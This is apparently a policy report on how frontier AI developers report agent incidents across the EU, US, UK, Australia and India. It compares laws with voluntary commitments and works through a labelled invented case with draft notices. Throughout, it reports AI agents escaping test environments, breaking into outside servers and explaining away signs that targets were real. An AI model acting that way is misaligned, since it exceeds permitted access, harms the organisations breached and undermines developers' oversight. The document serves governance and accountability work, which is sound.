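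A developer can't infer the rules in China, Japan, Singapore or South Korea from India's. In each country, the developer's lawyers would have to check whether the breached organisation or the company behind the agent must report, which office receives the report, and which event starts the reporting period.

The table compares Australia, the United Kingdom and India as of early December 2026.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | India |
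| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on developers to report agent incidents | Announced; legislation planned for 2027 | None; a Commons committee wants a bill | A request from CERT-In; unclear whether the general cyber duty applies |
| Who reports | Frontier AI companies, under the plan | Developers, if they choose | Affected organisations by law; developers on request |
| To whom | The Australian government; office not settled | No AI-specific recipient in law | CERT-In; developers should also tell the affected organisation |
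| How fast | "Rapidly"; no deadline set | The prime minister wants developers to be "quick" | Six hours after noticing for organisations; "promptly" for developers |
| Near misses | Review recommends exploring ways to support reports | Commons committee wants mandatory reporting | Request covers any contact with a real system |
| Protection for those who report | Under consideration | Commons committee wants more for whistleblowers | Not part of the October request |
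| Role of the AI safety institute | Would test models and advise the new regulator | Tests models; cannot compel or penalise developers | CERT-In, a cyber agency, leads instead |

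## What do voluntary commitments add where no rule binds?

Frontier developers have made many promises to governments since 2023, but few of them concern incidents. Among the main written agreements, only the EU's Code of Practice commits developers to report an incident to a government within a fixed number of days. The others leave developers to share information "as appropriate", or cover safeguards and model capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code when they briefed the European Commission in July, which may partly explain why they briefed it early. OpenAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, a broad international pledge from 2024, but still waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about an intrusion it had already documented.

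### Setting expectations where there is no law

In a country without a reporting law, officials and the public can still hold a company to its voluntary commitments. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began work on a set of such commitments in 2023. The resulting *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, available on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is meant to guide companies while governments develop more lasting rules.

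Under the Hiroshima code, developers should work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. They should also share information about security and safety risks with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate".

The code is broader than much of the law. It applies at every stage of a model's life, including development, so it covers internal tests. It doesn't limit reporting to one government, so Services Australia would count as a relevant authority after an intrusion into its own server. But the code commits developers only to "work towards" reporting, so they can't miss a deadline, and it lets them decide what is appropriate. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI could have argued that it was appropriate to finish investigating before telling anyone, which is close to the explanation it gave.

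Since February 2025, companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they follow the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports, and the organisation has since revised the scheme to attract more kinds of company. Companies use the framework to describe their practices rather than to report incidents. The questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks whether a company shares information about incidents with others and, "If so, how?", which a developer could answer truthfully and fully without mentioning any incident.

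The answers also depend on the company's honesty. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD's instructions for companies, estimates that the form takes three to four hours, asks companies to leave out confidential data, and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. But the OECD publishes the reports, so they are of some use after an incident. If a developer wrote that it shares incident information promptly with the authorities, anyone can compare that statement with what it did in the summer of 2026.

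### Adding detail to a vague legal duty

Unlike purely voluntary commitments, the EU's Code of Practice is backed by a law. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code specifies deadlines of 2 to 15 days and what each report must contain.

Signatories also have to look for incidents beyond their own logs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises this part of the Code in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give "downstream developers, users, and third parties" a clear way to report incidents to them. These requirements suit cases like the German wiki, where, as TNW points out, none of the monitoring in place caught the agents and outside researchers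 found them.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains the incident terms, so xAI has made the same reporting promise as the others. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list.

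Meta publicly refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. He had a point about incident reporting. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if a breach causes none of the harms listed in the Act. A company may reasonably object to a voluntary code that adds duties legislators left out. But this addition is the one that most helps an organisation whose systems an agent has entered, because few of the known intrusions clearly caused a listed harm.

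The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign. If the Act covered the test in which Meta's model hacked another company, Meta had to report any serious incident without undue delay, but it had not committed to a specific number of days. A company that hasn't signed must also show that it complies in some other way, which the Commission says brings more paperwork and less legal certainty.

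The AI Office checks whether signatories keep their promises. It also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Companies on the taskforce therefore already know some of the officials they would need to call after an incident.

### Covering conduct that the law leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The companies promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

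That wording fits the incidents of 2026 better than the reporting laws do. It covers incidents that cause neither a death nor a $1 billion loss, and models that are not on the market. If a prototype breaks out of a test and enters another company's systems, its developer has broken its promise.

However, the accord does not commit the developer to tell a government about this failure. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord says companies should identify and resolve problems "promptly", but it sets no deadline and does not commit them to warn the victim. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

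The quality of the outside check will depend on whom each company hires and what it lets them see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. California passed laws in October to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If companies use auditors who have gone through that process, outsiders will have more reason to trust the results.

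The promise to monitor still matters for reporting, since a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. In July, a Commission official told reporters that the incidents showed how important it was for developers to have the necessary monitoring in place, according to The Indian Express. One of the main causes of delay in the Medicare case was the company's failure to search its old test runs, which an auditor could have found.

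The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to set a common deadline for telling victims and authorities about an incident. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to report incidents within three days would probably be easier to defend than one on the pace of development, because it doesn't limit what the companies make or sell.

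The US government has a second voluntary scheme, based on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It lets federal officials examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind the order. The framework was still confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether it included a promise to report incidents. Even if it did, a research prototype never meant for release, like the one in the Hugging Face breach, might never enter the scheme.

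### Evaluators inside the company

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator working inside a company could learn of an incident before company lawyers have prepared an account of it. Whether an authority would also hear sooner depends on what the evaluator may tell outsiders. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove most kinds of non-public information from their report. An embedded evaluator on similar terms could know about an intrusion for weeks without being able to warn the victim.

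The companies could solve this by letting evaluators contact a named authority if the developer has not done so within a few days. The pledge would then provide a check on notification as well as on safety. But companies would be less willing to work with evaluators and might show them less.

### Promises to particular governments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The signatories mainly promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not mention notifying anyone of an incident. If information is too sensitive to publish, the companies agree to share it with "trusted actors, including their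 respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for all four developers in the 2026 cases. Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's Seoul promise directed it to the US government when its agent entered a server in Australia. Nobody has the job of checking compliance, and companies only explain how governments and other outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether they keep to their own frameworks.

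The frameworks did little to fill this gap. In November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face breach, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the companies had promised to contact governments about other things:

- **Anthropic** would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels.
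- **Google DeepMind** would "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Both promises depend on how capable a model is. A company could keep them and never report that one of its agents had broken into a hospital's computer systems, if it had already reported the model's abilities or considered them unremarkable. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its promise may have changed.

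Some companies also have agreements with individual governments. In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic and described it as a statement of "shared understanding and intent". GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to share findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. The company has similar arrangements with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

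The reported terms do not include notice of incidents, but the promise to share findings could still cover an incident. In August, Anthropic found that its models had explained away signs that a target was real. This seems like the kind of risk Australia's institute would want to hear about, even though no Australian government system was involved. It is not known whether Anthropic told the institute separately or left it to read the public post.

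The Australian government signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft later in April. Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that OpenAI has one with the state of South Australia. OpenAI's agents are not known to have contacted any of that state's agencies. After an incident, the most useful part of such an agreement may be that each side knows whom to call, and a contact in a state premier's office is a poor substitute for one at the national cyber authorities.

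The clearest promises to a government outside the EU came after the Medicare incident. OpenAI promised to tell authorities "quickly" if its models had attacked other government platforms, and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that it would give notice within days of detecting misaligned activity. Anthropic's promise comes closest to a deadline, but one of its managers made it while answering a committee, and the company faces no penalty for breaking it.

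The table compares the promises. "None" means that the known terms contain no promise to notify a government of an incident.

| Commitment | Promise to report incidents | Which government | How fast | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima code | To "work towards" reporting | Any relevant authority | No deadline | Companies answer for their own reports; the OECD publishes them |
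| EU Code of Practice | Yes | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| White House accord | None | | | Outside auditor and board committee |
| Embedded evaluators | None | | | The evaluators, on terms agreed with the company |
| Seoul commitments | None; sensitive information shared "as appropriate" | Home government | No deadline | Nobody named |
| Company frameworks, November 2025 | None; two companies promised notices about dangerous abilities | US for Anthropic; "appropriate" authorities for Google | No deadline | Mostly the companies themselves |
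| Anthropic's memorandum with Australia | None reported; findings on risks shared | Australia | No deadline reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's September promise | Yes, for attacks on government platforms | The authorities affected | "Quickly" | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's October promise | Yes, for misaligned activity | Australia | Within days | Nobody named |

### Did the promises change what developers did?

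The July briefings in Brussels are the best evidence that a commitment helped. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days, and both briefed the Commission before going public. The Seoul commitments can't explain this, because the Commission is not either company's home government. If a promise was responsible, it was probably the five-day reporting promise, which set a deadline and named a recipient.

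It is harder to tell whether the Code worked in Google's case. Google also signed it, and its models hacked three companies in May, but the public did not hear about the hacks until September. Google may have told the Commission privately soon after discovering them, in which case the Code worked out of public view. But if Google knew and said nothing, signing the Code made no difference. It is similarly unclear whether the Code worked in OpenAI's case, because the Commission won't reveal when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

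The Medicare case shows more clearly that a company can make general promises and still give late notice. The Seoul commitments were more than two years old by then. OpenAI had also told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its incident response relied on "close coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams". Yet it sent the Medicare notice to an inbox for reports of software flaws. Perhaps the coordination worked for incidents involving OpenAI's products, such as a model update that it had to withdraw, but nobody had extended it to an agent in a training run.

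Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the institute a more concrete answer. It claimed that it had a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies, and that it had run at least one full emergency exercise in the previous year. No incident is known to have tested these arrangements. Still, a list of telephone numbers and a person on duty might have helped OpenAI in August more than another statement of principle.

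Promises between companies are just as hard to assess. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about certain vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI, and a contractor's test environment with an open internet connection could be such a flaw. Several members used the same contractor, Irregular. After Anthropic found the problem in late July, a warning through the forum could have prompted the others to check their own tests. It is not known whether Anthropic sent one.

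At the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute has since tested many advanced models, so the delay did not mean that the companies had abandoned the promise. A similar delay would matter more for an incident notice, which loses much of its value if it arrives months late.

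### Why the cases can't settle the question

Nobody can know what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done in July without the Code. They were also under other pressures, any of which could have been enough to make them act as they did. The AI Act's own reporting duty was already in force and arguably covered the Hugging Face breach. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. Hugging Face had announced its breach and was already tracing the attacker.

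The companies that signed the Code might have briefed the Commission even without signing, since a company that wants good relations with the Commission has a reason both to sign and to brief it early. Testing whether signing made a difference would require comparing them with a similar developer that had an incident but had not signed. Meta is the obvious candidate, but there is no public record of which authorities it told or when.

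The two briefings are also not independent tests, because Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. Once OpenAI had briefed the Commission, Anthropic would have found it awkward to let officials learn about its own incidents from the news.

The failures don't show that voluntary commitments have no effect, either. The Medicare email was late, but OpenAI had no clear legal duty to send it. Without its earlier promises and the attention they brought, the company might have written later or not at all. The dates on which companies found each incident and told each authority would be better evidence. Governments hold some of these dates and could publish them without revealing anything about how the agents got in.

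### The case for relying on promises

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Australia, New York and Illinois will have no duty to report such incidents in force before 2027. Until then, there would be little to hold developers to without voluntary commitments.

Promises can also be broader and more detailed than a law. A legislator would have trouble defining reportable misalignment in advance, but a company with its own disclosure scheme, like OpenAI's, can try a definition, see which cases it covers and change it. The G7 called the Hiroshima code a "living document" for a similar reason.

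A promise can also apply in every country at once. A reporting law generally covers companies with some connection to the place that passed it, but an agent can enter a server anywhere. If a developer promised to notify the owner of any affected system within three days, a hospital in a country with no AI law would get the same warning as one in Germany.

### The case against

A company that makes voluntary disclosures chooses what to disclose. OpenAI left the Medicare incident out of its first six misalignment reports. That may have been right, since Services Australia was still dealing with the flaw, but readers had no way to know that a more serious case existed. A regulator with a right to the full list of incidents could have judged whether the omission was justified.

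Companies can also change their promises without anyone's permission. The Seoul commitments explicitly let signatories alter their approach as long as they explain the change publicly. A developer could leave the EU's Code as well, but it would gain much less by leaving because the AI Act would still require it to report serious incidents. This is a good reason to prefer commitments backed by law.

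Developers complain that openness invites regulatory and legal action. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received formal requests from the Commission despite their voluntary briefings, and California's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI has admitted. A rival that never searched its logs has made no admissions and faces no such lawsuit. To address this problem, Australia's parliamentary committee proposed the limited-use protections that Piper Alderman described.

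The complaint is only partly convincing. Much of the criticism of OpenAI over the Medicare incident and the German wiki has been about its delay and silence. A company that reports early will still face questions about how its agent escaped, but not about why it kept quiet.

A more serious problem is that specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. In the United States, a company that guarantees notice within three days and then takes thirty could face a deception claim. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the deadlines and named recipients that make a promise useful to whoever is waiting for notice. This may help explain why so few of the commitments contain either.

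### Developers' own calls for binding rules

Some companies that make these promises also want legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. A binding rule would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, because competitors would have to report as well.

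The White House accord says more tentatively that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Its signatories included Meta, which had rejected the EU's Code, and a president who opposes strict regulation, so the text may reflect what all of them could accept rather than what OpenAI or Anthropic would choose alone.

Supporting regulation in general also commits a company to very little. That support means more when the company backs a specific deadline, accepts that the rules cover internal tests, and agrees to let a regulator see its logs. OpenAI's proposal to California goes some way towards this by covering internal tests. A company may still support a law partly because it hopes the law will replace stricter ones elsewhere.

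Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that shares many of the accord's principles. According to Crowell & Moring, it includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. None of these would by itself require a developer to tell an authority that its agent had broken into somebody's computers, so the bill would need a separate reporting duty.

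## How can one incident be handled with several countries at once?

A developer whose agent has entered systems in several countries should warn every affected organisation on the day it finds out and call the national cyber agencies within hours. It can then write its separate legal reports from one shared record of the facts. The law requires little of this. The developer can't rely on one government to warn another, because none of the main official channels between governments is publicly known to have carried a report of an agent incident.

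### An invented example

The following case is invented. At 9 am on Monday 7 December 2026, security staff at a large frontier developer in San Francisco confirm that an agent in an internal test entered three outside servers on 20 November. The servers belong to a hospital in Germany, which keeps statistics on its server, a university in California, and a transport agency in New South Wales, Australia. The agent used a flaw in the statistics software that all three servers run. It read reports and settings files but no information about individuals. It damaged nothing and did not try to deceive the developer. The model is an unreleased prototype, and the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

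The table shows what should happen next, under the law as of early December 2026.

| Date | Who acts | Step | Is there a duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 December | Developer | Stops the test, saves its records and tells all three organisations | No clear duty, but it should |
| 7 December | Developer | Tells the software's maker about the flaw | No clear duty, but it should |
| 7–8 December | Developer | Calls the German, American and Australian cyber agencies | No clear duty, but it should |
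| 8 December | Hospital | Sends an early warning under NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive | Only if the directive covers the hospital and the incident is significant |
| 8 December | Software maker | Sends an early warning under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Disputed |
| 10 December | Hospital and software maker | Send fuller notifications under the same two laws | On the same conditions |
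| Without undue delay | Developer | Reports to the AI Office under the AI Act | Disputed; probably no duty |
| 12 December | Developer | Sends its first report to the AI Office under the Code | Promised, but disputed for a prototype |
| 22 December | Developer | Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably no duty |
| 8 January 2027 | Developer | Updates the AI Office, if it filed its first report on Friday 11 December | Follows from the first report |
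| 30 March 2027 | Developer | Sends the AI Office a final report, if it resolved the incident on 29 January | Follows from the first report |

On these facts, no law clearly obliges the developer to tell any of the three organisations. Australia's planned reporting duty is not yet law, and those in New York and Illinois start on 1 January. California's law probably doesn't apply because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. If investigators find signs of deception in January, the developer has to reconsider, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would arguably run from that discovery.

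The promise to the AI Office is the closest to a firm deadline. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the five days start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the developer can't wait until it understands the cause. The Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests it includes internal tests. But its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the developer could argue that a prototype is not yet a model under the Act. It could also argue that reading some statistics is not a *serious* breach. It should probably file a report anyway, since the Commission does not treat one as an admission of wrongdoing.

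One report to the AI Office can cover all three intrusions. The Code lets companies combine similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the first one. Including the Californian and Australian servers would help officials see that the agent did the same thing repeatedly. Companies can also recommend steps to the authorities, and this developer could ask for help warning other European users of the software.

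The ordinary cyber security duties here fall on the hospital rather than the AI developer. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. However, an intrusion into a server full of statistics may not be significant enough to report.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report in similar 24-hour and 72-hour stages when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their products. The deadlines for the software's maker would start when it received the developer's message. However, the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and lawyers could argue about whether that includes an agent that nobody told to attack anyone. The maker would be wise to assume that it does, because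 somebody else may have found the same flaw.

The developer also has to account for time zones. At 9 am in San Francisco it is 6 pm in Berlin and 4 am on Tuesday in Sydney, so an email could go unread in both places. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at AI companies and in government, with 24-hour emergency phone lines. American nuclear plants already work this way and must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. Until AI has a similar system, the developer should phone the national cyber agencies and ask them to reach the hospital and the transport agency if nobody there answers.

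### If the agent took personal data

Suppose instead that the agent copied patients' diagnoses, students' records and drivers' addresses. The new duties fall mainly on the organisations that held the data:

- **The hospital** must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the developer reaches it at 6 pm on Monday, it has until 6 pm on Thursday 10 December. It must also tell the patients if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.
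- **The university** may have to tell the affected Californians, depending on which details the agent copied and whether they were encrypted.
- **The transport agency** must notify the New South Wales privacy commissioner if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. Australia's federal breach scheme generally does not cover state agencies.

None of them can do this well without the developer, which may have the only complete list of what the agent copied. If the developer takes until Thursday to produce the list, it uses up all 72 hours the hospital has to notify its authority. The hospital can send an incomplete notification and add to it later, so the developer should hand over a rough list on Monday.

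The developer's position also becomes harder, because the incident may now involve an infringement of fundamental rights, one of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Code allows 15 days to report such an infringement, but the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would still come first. California's frontier AI law would treat the case as before, because the data theft physically injures nobody.

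If the agent's records contain the patients' diagnoses, the developer now holds a copy of them. It is debatable whether European data protection law applies to an American company that never meant to collect the data. Either way, the hospital will want the developer to delete the copy, and the police may want it kept as evidence. The developer could lock the copy away, record who opens it, and ask both authorities in writing before destroying anything. It should also remove the patients' details before showing the records to an outside evaluator.

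### If the model was already on sale

If the agent had taken no personal data but had run on a model that the developer sells in Europe, the AI Act's exemption for testing before release and the argument about prototypes would no longer apply. But the Act would still require one of the harms it lists, and it is hard to see how reading some statistics would cause one.

The two changes therefore affect different parts of the test for the AI Act's reporting duty:

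| | No personal data taken | Personal data taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased model | Doubtful on both the model and the harm | Doubtful mainly on the model |
| Released model | Doubtful mainly on the harm | Hard to deny |

The Code also weakens the argument that a model with its safeguards switched off is a different model. Its glossary generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model when a company assesses and reduces systemic risk.

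If the model has been released, customers who had nothing to do with the test may be running agents on it that could behave in the same way, so the first notice to the authorities should name the product. The AI Office could ask for corrective measures, and customers would need to know whether to limit what their agents can access. Californian law would apply in much the same way, since it covers both released and unreleased models.

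### What the first notice should contain

The developer can send a short notice right away and a full report once the incident is over or officials ask for it, as Arnold and Llerena proposed. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow fairly relaxed reporting timelines. That seems right for a government that wants to learn from the incident, but the hospital needs to know at once that somebody has been inside its server.

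A first notice can be very short. OpenAI's email to Services Australia had five paragraphs, according to Antena 3, and its brevity was not what went wrong. In the invented case, the message to the hospital could read:

> On 20 November 2026, an AI agent that we were testing entered your statistics server without your permission or ours. We confirmed this today. The agent read 14 reports and one settings file. The settings file may contain passwords, so please replace any it holds. We have stopped the test and saved its records. We do not yet know whether the agent read anything else, or whether anyone else has used the same flaw. The agent also entered systems in the United States and Australia. We are sending the technical details separately by a secure route. You can call our security lead at any hour on the number below. We will write again by 6 pm on Wednesday, Berlin time, even if we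 have learned nothing new.

The notice lists the system the hospital should examine, the date to look for in its logs and the passwords to change. It separates what the developer knows from what the developer does not know. It also promises a second message, so the hospital can plan around that instead of guessing whether silence means good news.

OpenAI's later statement on the Australian incidents is a reasonable model for the follow-up. The version reproduced by IT-Online describes, organisation by organisation, what the agents obtained and what they did not reach. A developer could use that format within a day or two and mark the points that are still unresolved.

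Arnold and Llerena list the details that the public still lacked about the Hugging Face breach in July and draw partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. The table divides these details between the two documents.

| Subject | First notice | Full report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing harm | Whether the agent still has access | What the victims' own logs confirm |
| Detection | Dates of the intrusion and its discovery | How the developer found it, and which earlier warnings it missed |
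| Control | Whether the developer has stopped the agent | How much time and effort that took |
| Test environment | Whether the test was meant to have internet access | How hard it was to escape, and whether the developer had secured it adequately |
| Model | Whether it is on sale | How its safeguards and tools differed from those of public models |
| Task | One sentence on what the agent was supposed to do | The prompts and incentives that may have encouraged the behaviour |
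| People informed | Which countries' authorities know | When each victim, regulator and police force heard |
| Next steps | Whether the test is paused | When and under what safeguards it will restart |
| Uncertainty | The main unanswered questions | Remaining doubts about the model's abilities and the new safeguards |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats how much causal detail a first report should include as an unsettled question. The European Commission asks early on what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definite root cause for the final report. The hospital can wait even for the likely cause, unless it changes what staff should do. On Monday evening, they don't need to know whether the agent's instructions were careless or its training rewarded persistence, although by February the AI Office will mainly want an answer to that question.

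A short notice is less useful if the developer waits until it feels sure before sending it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that the company contacts an organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He did not commit to a number of days. "Immediately" means little if the company alone decides when it is confident. In the invented case, the developer has matched its agent's records to three real servers, which is enough to be confident.

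### Different definitions of the same event

The developer's lawyers will probably report the three intrusions to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach but conclude that they are not a critical safety incident under California law. Both can be correct. But a California official who later reads about the report to the AI Office may suspect that the company told Europe more than its home state. The developer can avoid this by sending California a voluntary notice that explains why it does not think the legal definition applies.

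More countries would add more definitions of a reportable incident. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on serious incident reporting in force, with several kinds of deadline. Under guidance for South Korea's financial sector, a concern that an incident *may* occur is enough for a report to the supervisor. India lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours, which strengthens the case that an Indian victim would have to report an agent's intrusion. If the developer finds a fourth server in a Korean bank or an Indian hospital, it can't simply reuse the analysis it did for Germany.

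Inconsistent dates would be more damaging than inconsistent labels. One team might tell the AI Office that the company became aware on 7 December, while another tells Australian authorities that a monitoring alert flagged the activity on 3 December. Both could be fair answers to the questions asked, but together they look like concealment. The developer should keep a single timeline in universal time, with separate entries for the first alert, the first human review and the confirmation. It should base every report on that timeline and, when it corrects a report in one country, send the correction to the others the same day.

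### Confidential in one country, public in another

California exempts reports under its frontier AI law from public records requests, but a voluntary email to a public university may not be exempt. In Australia, the messages about the Medicare incident became public through parliament. The developer should therefore assume that anything it writes to one recipient may reach the others, and leave any description of an unrepaired flaw out of the main message.

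Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish clearly between publishing information and giving it confidentially to a regulator. Publication can expose a company to copying or attack, but officials have a legal duty to protect what they receive. In the invented case, a developer may use "confidentiality" to justify telling nobody. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish the agent's full records, but a poor reason to withhold them from the AI Office.

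Protection from penalties in one country also doesn't automatically apply in another. Australia is considering limits on how regulators can use a company's own report against it. A Californian court would not automatically respect such limits, nor would it have to follow the European Commission's view that reporting is not an admission. A lawyer reviewing the Australian notice will therefore probably treat it as something that could be used as evidence in California. This makes it more important for the developer to agree the wording of a basic notice before any incident.

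### Evidence for the police

Police in all three places could open an inquiry, since each server's owner may report an intrusion. The developer should save the agent's instructions, reasoning and network records, the exact version of the model, and a list of everyone who has handled them. It must not let staff reconnect to the hospital's server to check what the agent saw or to delete files it left behind. Reconnecting would be a second unauthorised entry, this time by a person, and could destroy evidence.

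*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes recording agents' communications and anchoring the evidence to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, so that later changes can be detected. Three police forces might then trust the same copy. The method would help only if the developer had installed it before the test. The paper acknowledges that the method can't identify the responsible operator or determine whether an incident is reportable.

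Police may ask the developer to keep quiet during their inquiry. That makes sense when publicity would warn a criminal, but here the suspect is the company, which already knows about the inquiry. If the FBI asks for silence, the developer should get the request in writing and check whether it covers warnings to a German hospital. A vague request should not stop the developer from warning the hospital that its patients' data is exposed.

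### When a government hears from somebody else

A hospital employee could tell a German newspaper about the intrusion on Tuesday morning, before anyone in Sydney has opened the developer's email. The Australian minister would then learn from the press that an American AI agent had entered a state agency's systems. Journalists would ask why Germany heard first, even if the developer had sent all its messages within ten minutes of each other.

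The calls to national cyber agencies are meant to prevent this. Each caller should name the other countries involved and say when the developer plans to make a public statement. In the invented case, that might be Thursday 17 December, provided all three organisations have closed the flaw by then. The developer should have a short, accurate statement ready in case the incident becomes public sooner.

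The victims may not want the developer to identify them to other governments. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI lets the organisations affected by its old test runs decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account. The developer could use the same approach in its private reports to governments. Australian authorities need to know that the agent also entered a German health organisation, but they don't need the organisation's name.

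Governments also want to know about incidents that have no victims in their own countries. On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the big AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. The request is reasonable if organisations in Singapore run the same statistics software. But the developer can't brief every government separately on the first day, so a warning through the cyber agencies or the software's maker would reach more people who need to act.

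Lehane said that some governments prefer a deep analysis, while others want to know "as soon as we know". The developer can satisfy both by sending every government the short notice and letting each choose whether to join the early technical calls or wait for the full report.

### How governments can pass the information on

By 11 December, the AI Office may have a detailed report that would be useful to the US and Australian governments. According to Arnold and Llerena, Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Office to share such information with them under a confidentiality agreement. They argue that the United States and its close allies should set up these agreements, because each will hold information that could protect the others.

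The article permits sharing but does not guarantee it. Officials would still have to consider the interests listed in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, which include trade secrets, national security and the integrity of criminal proceedings. There is no public record of officials sharing information about an agent incident in this way. The developer could make sharing easier by giving the AI Office written consent to pass on a version of its report, but it should still call the American and Australian authorities itself.

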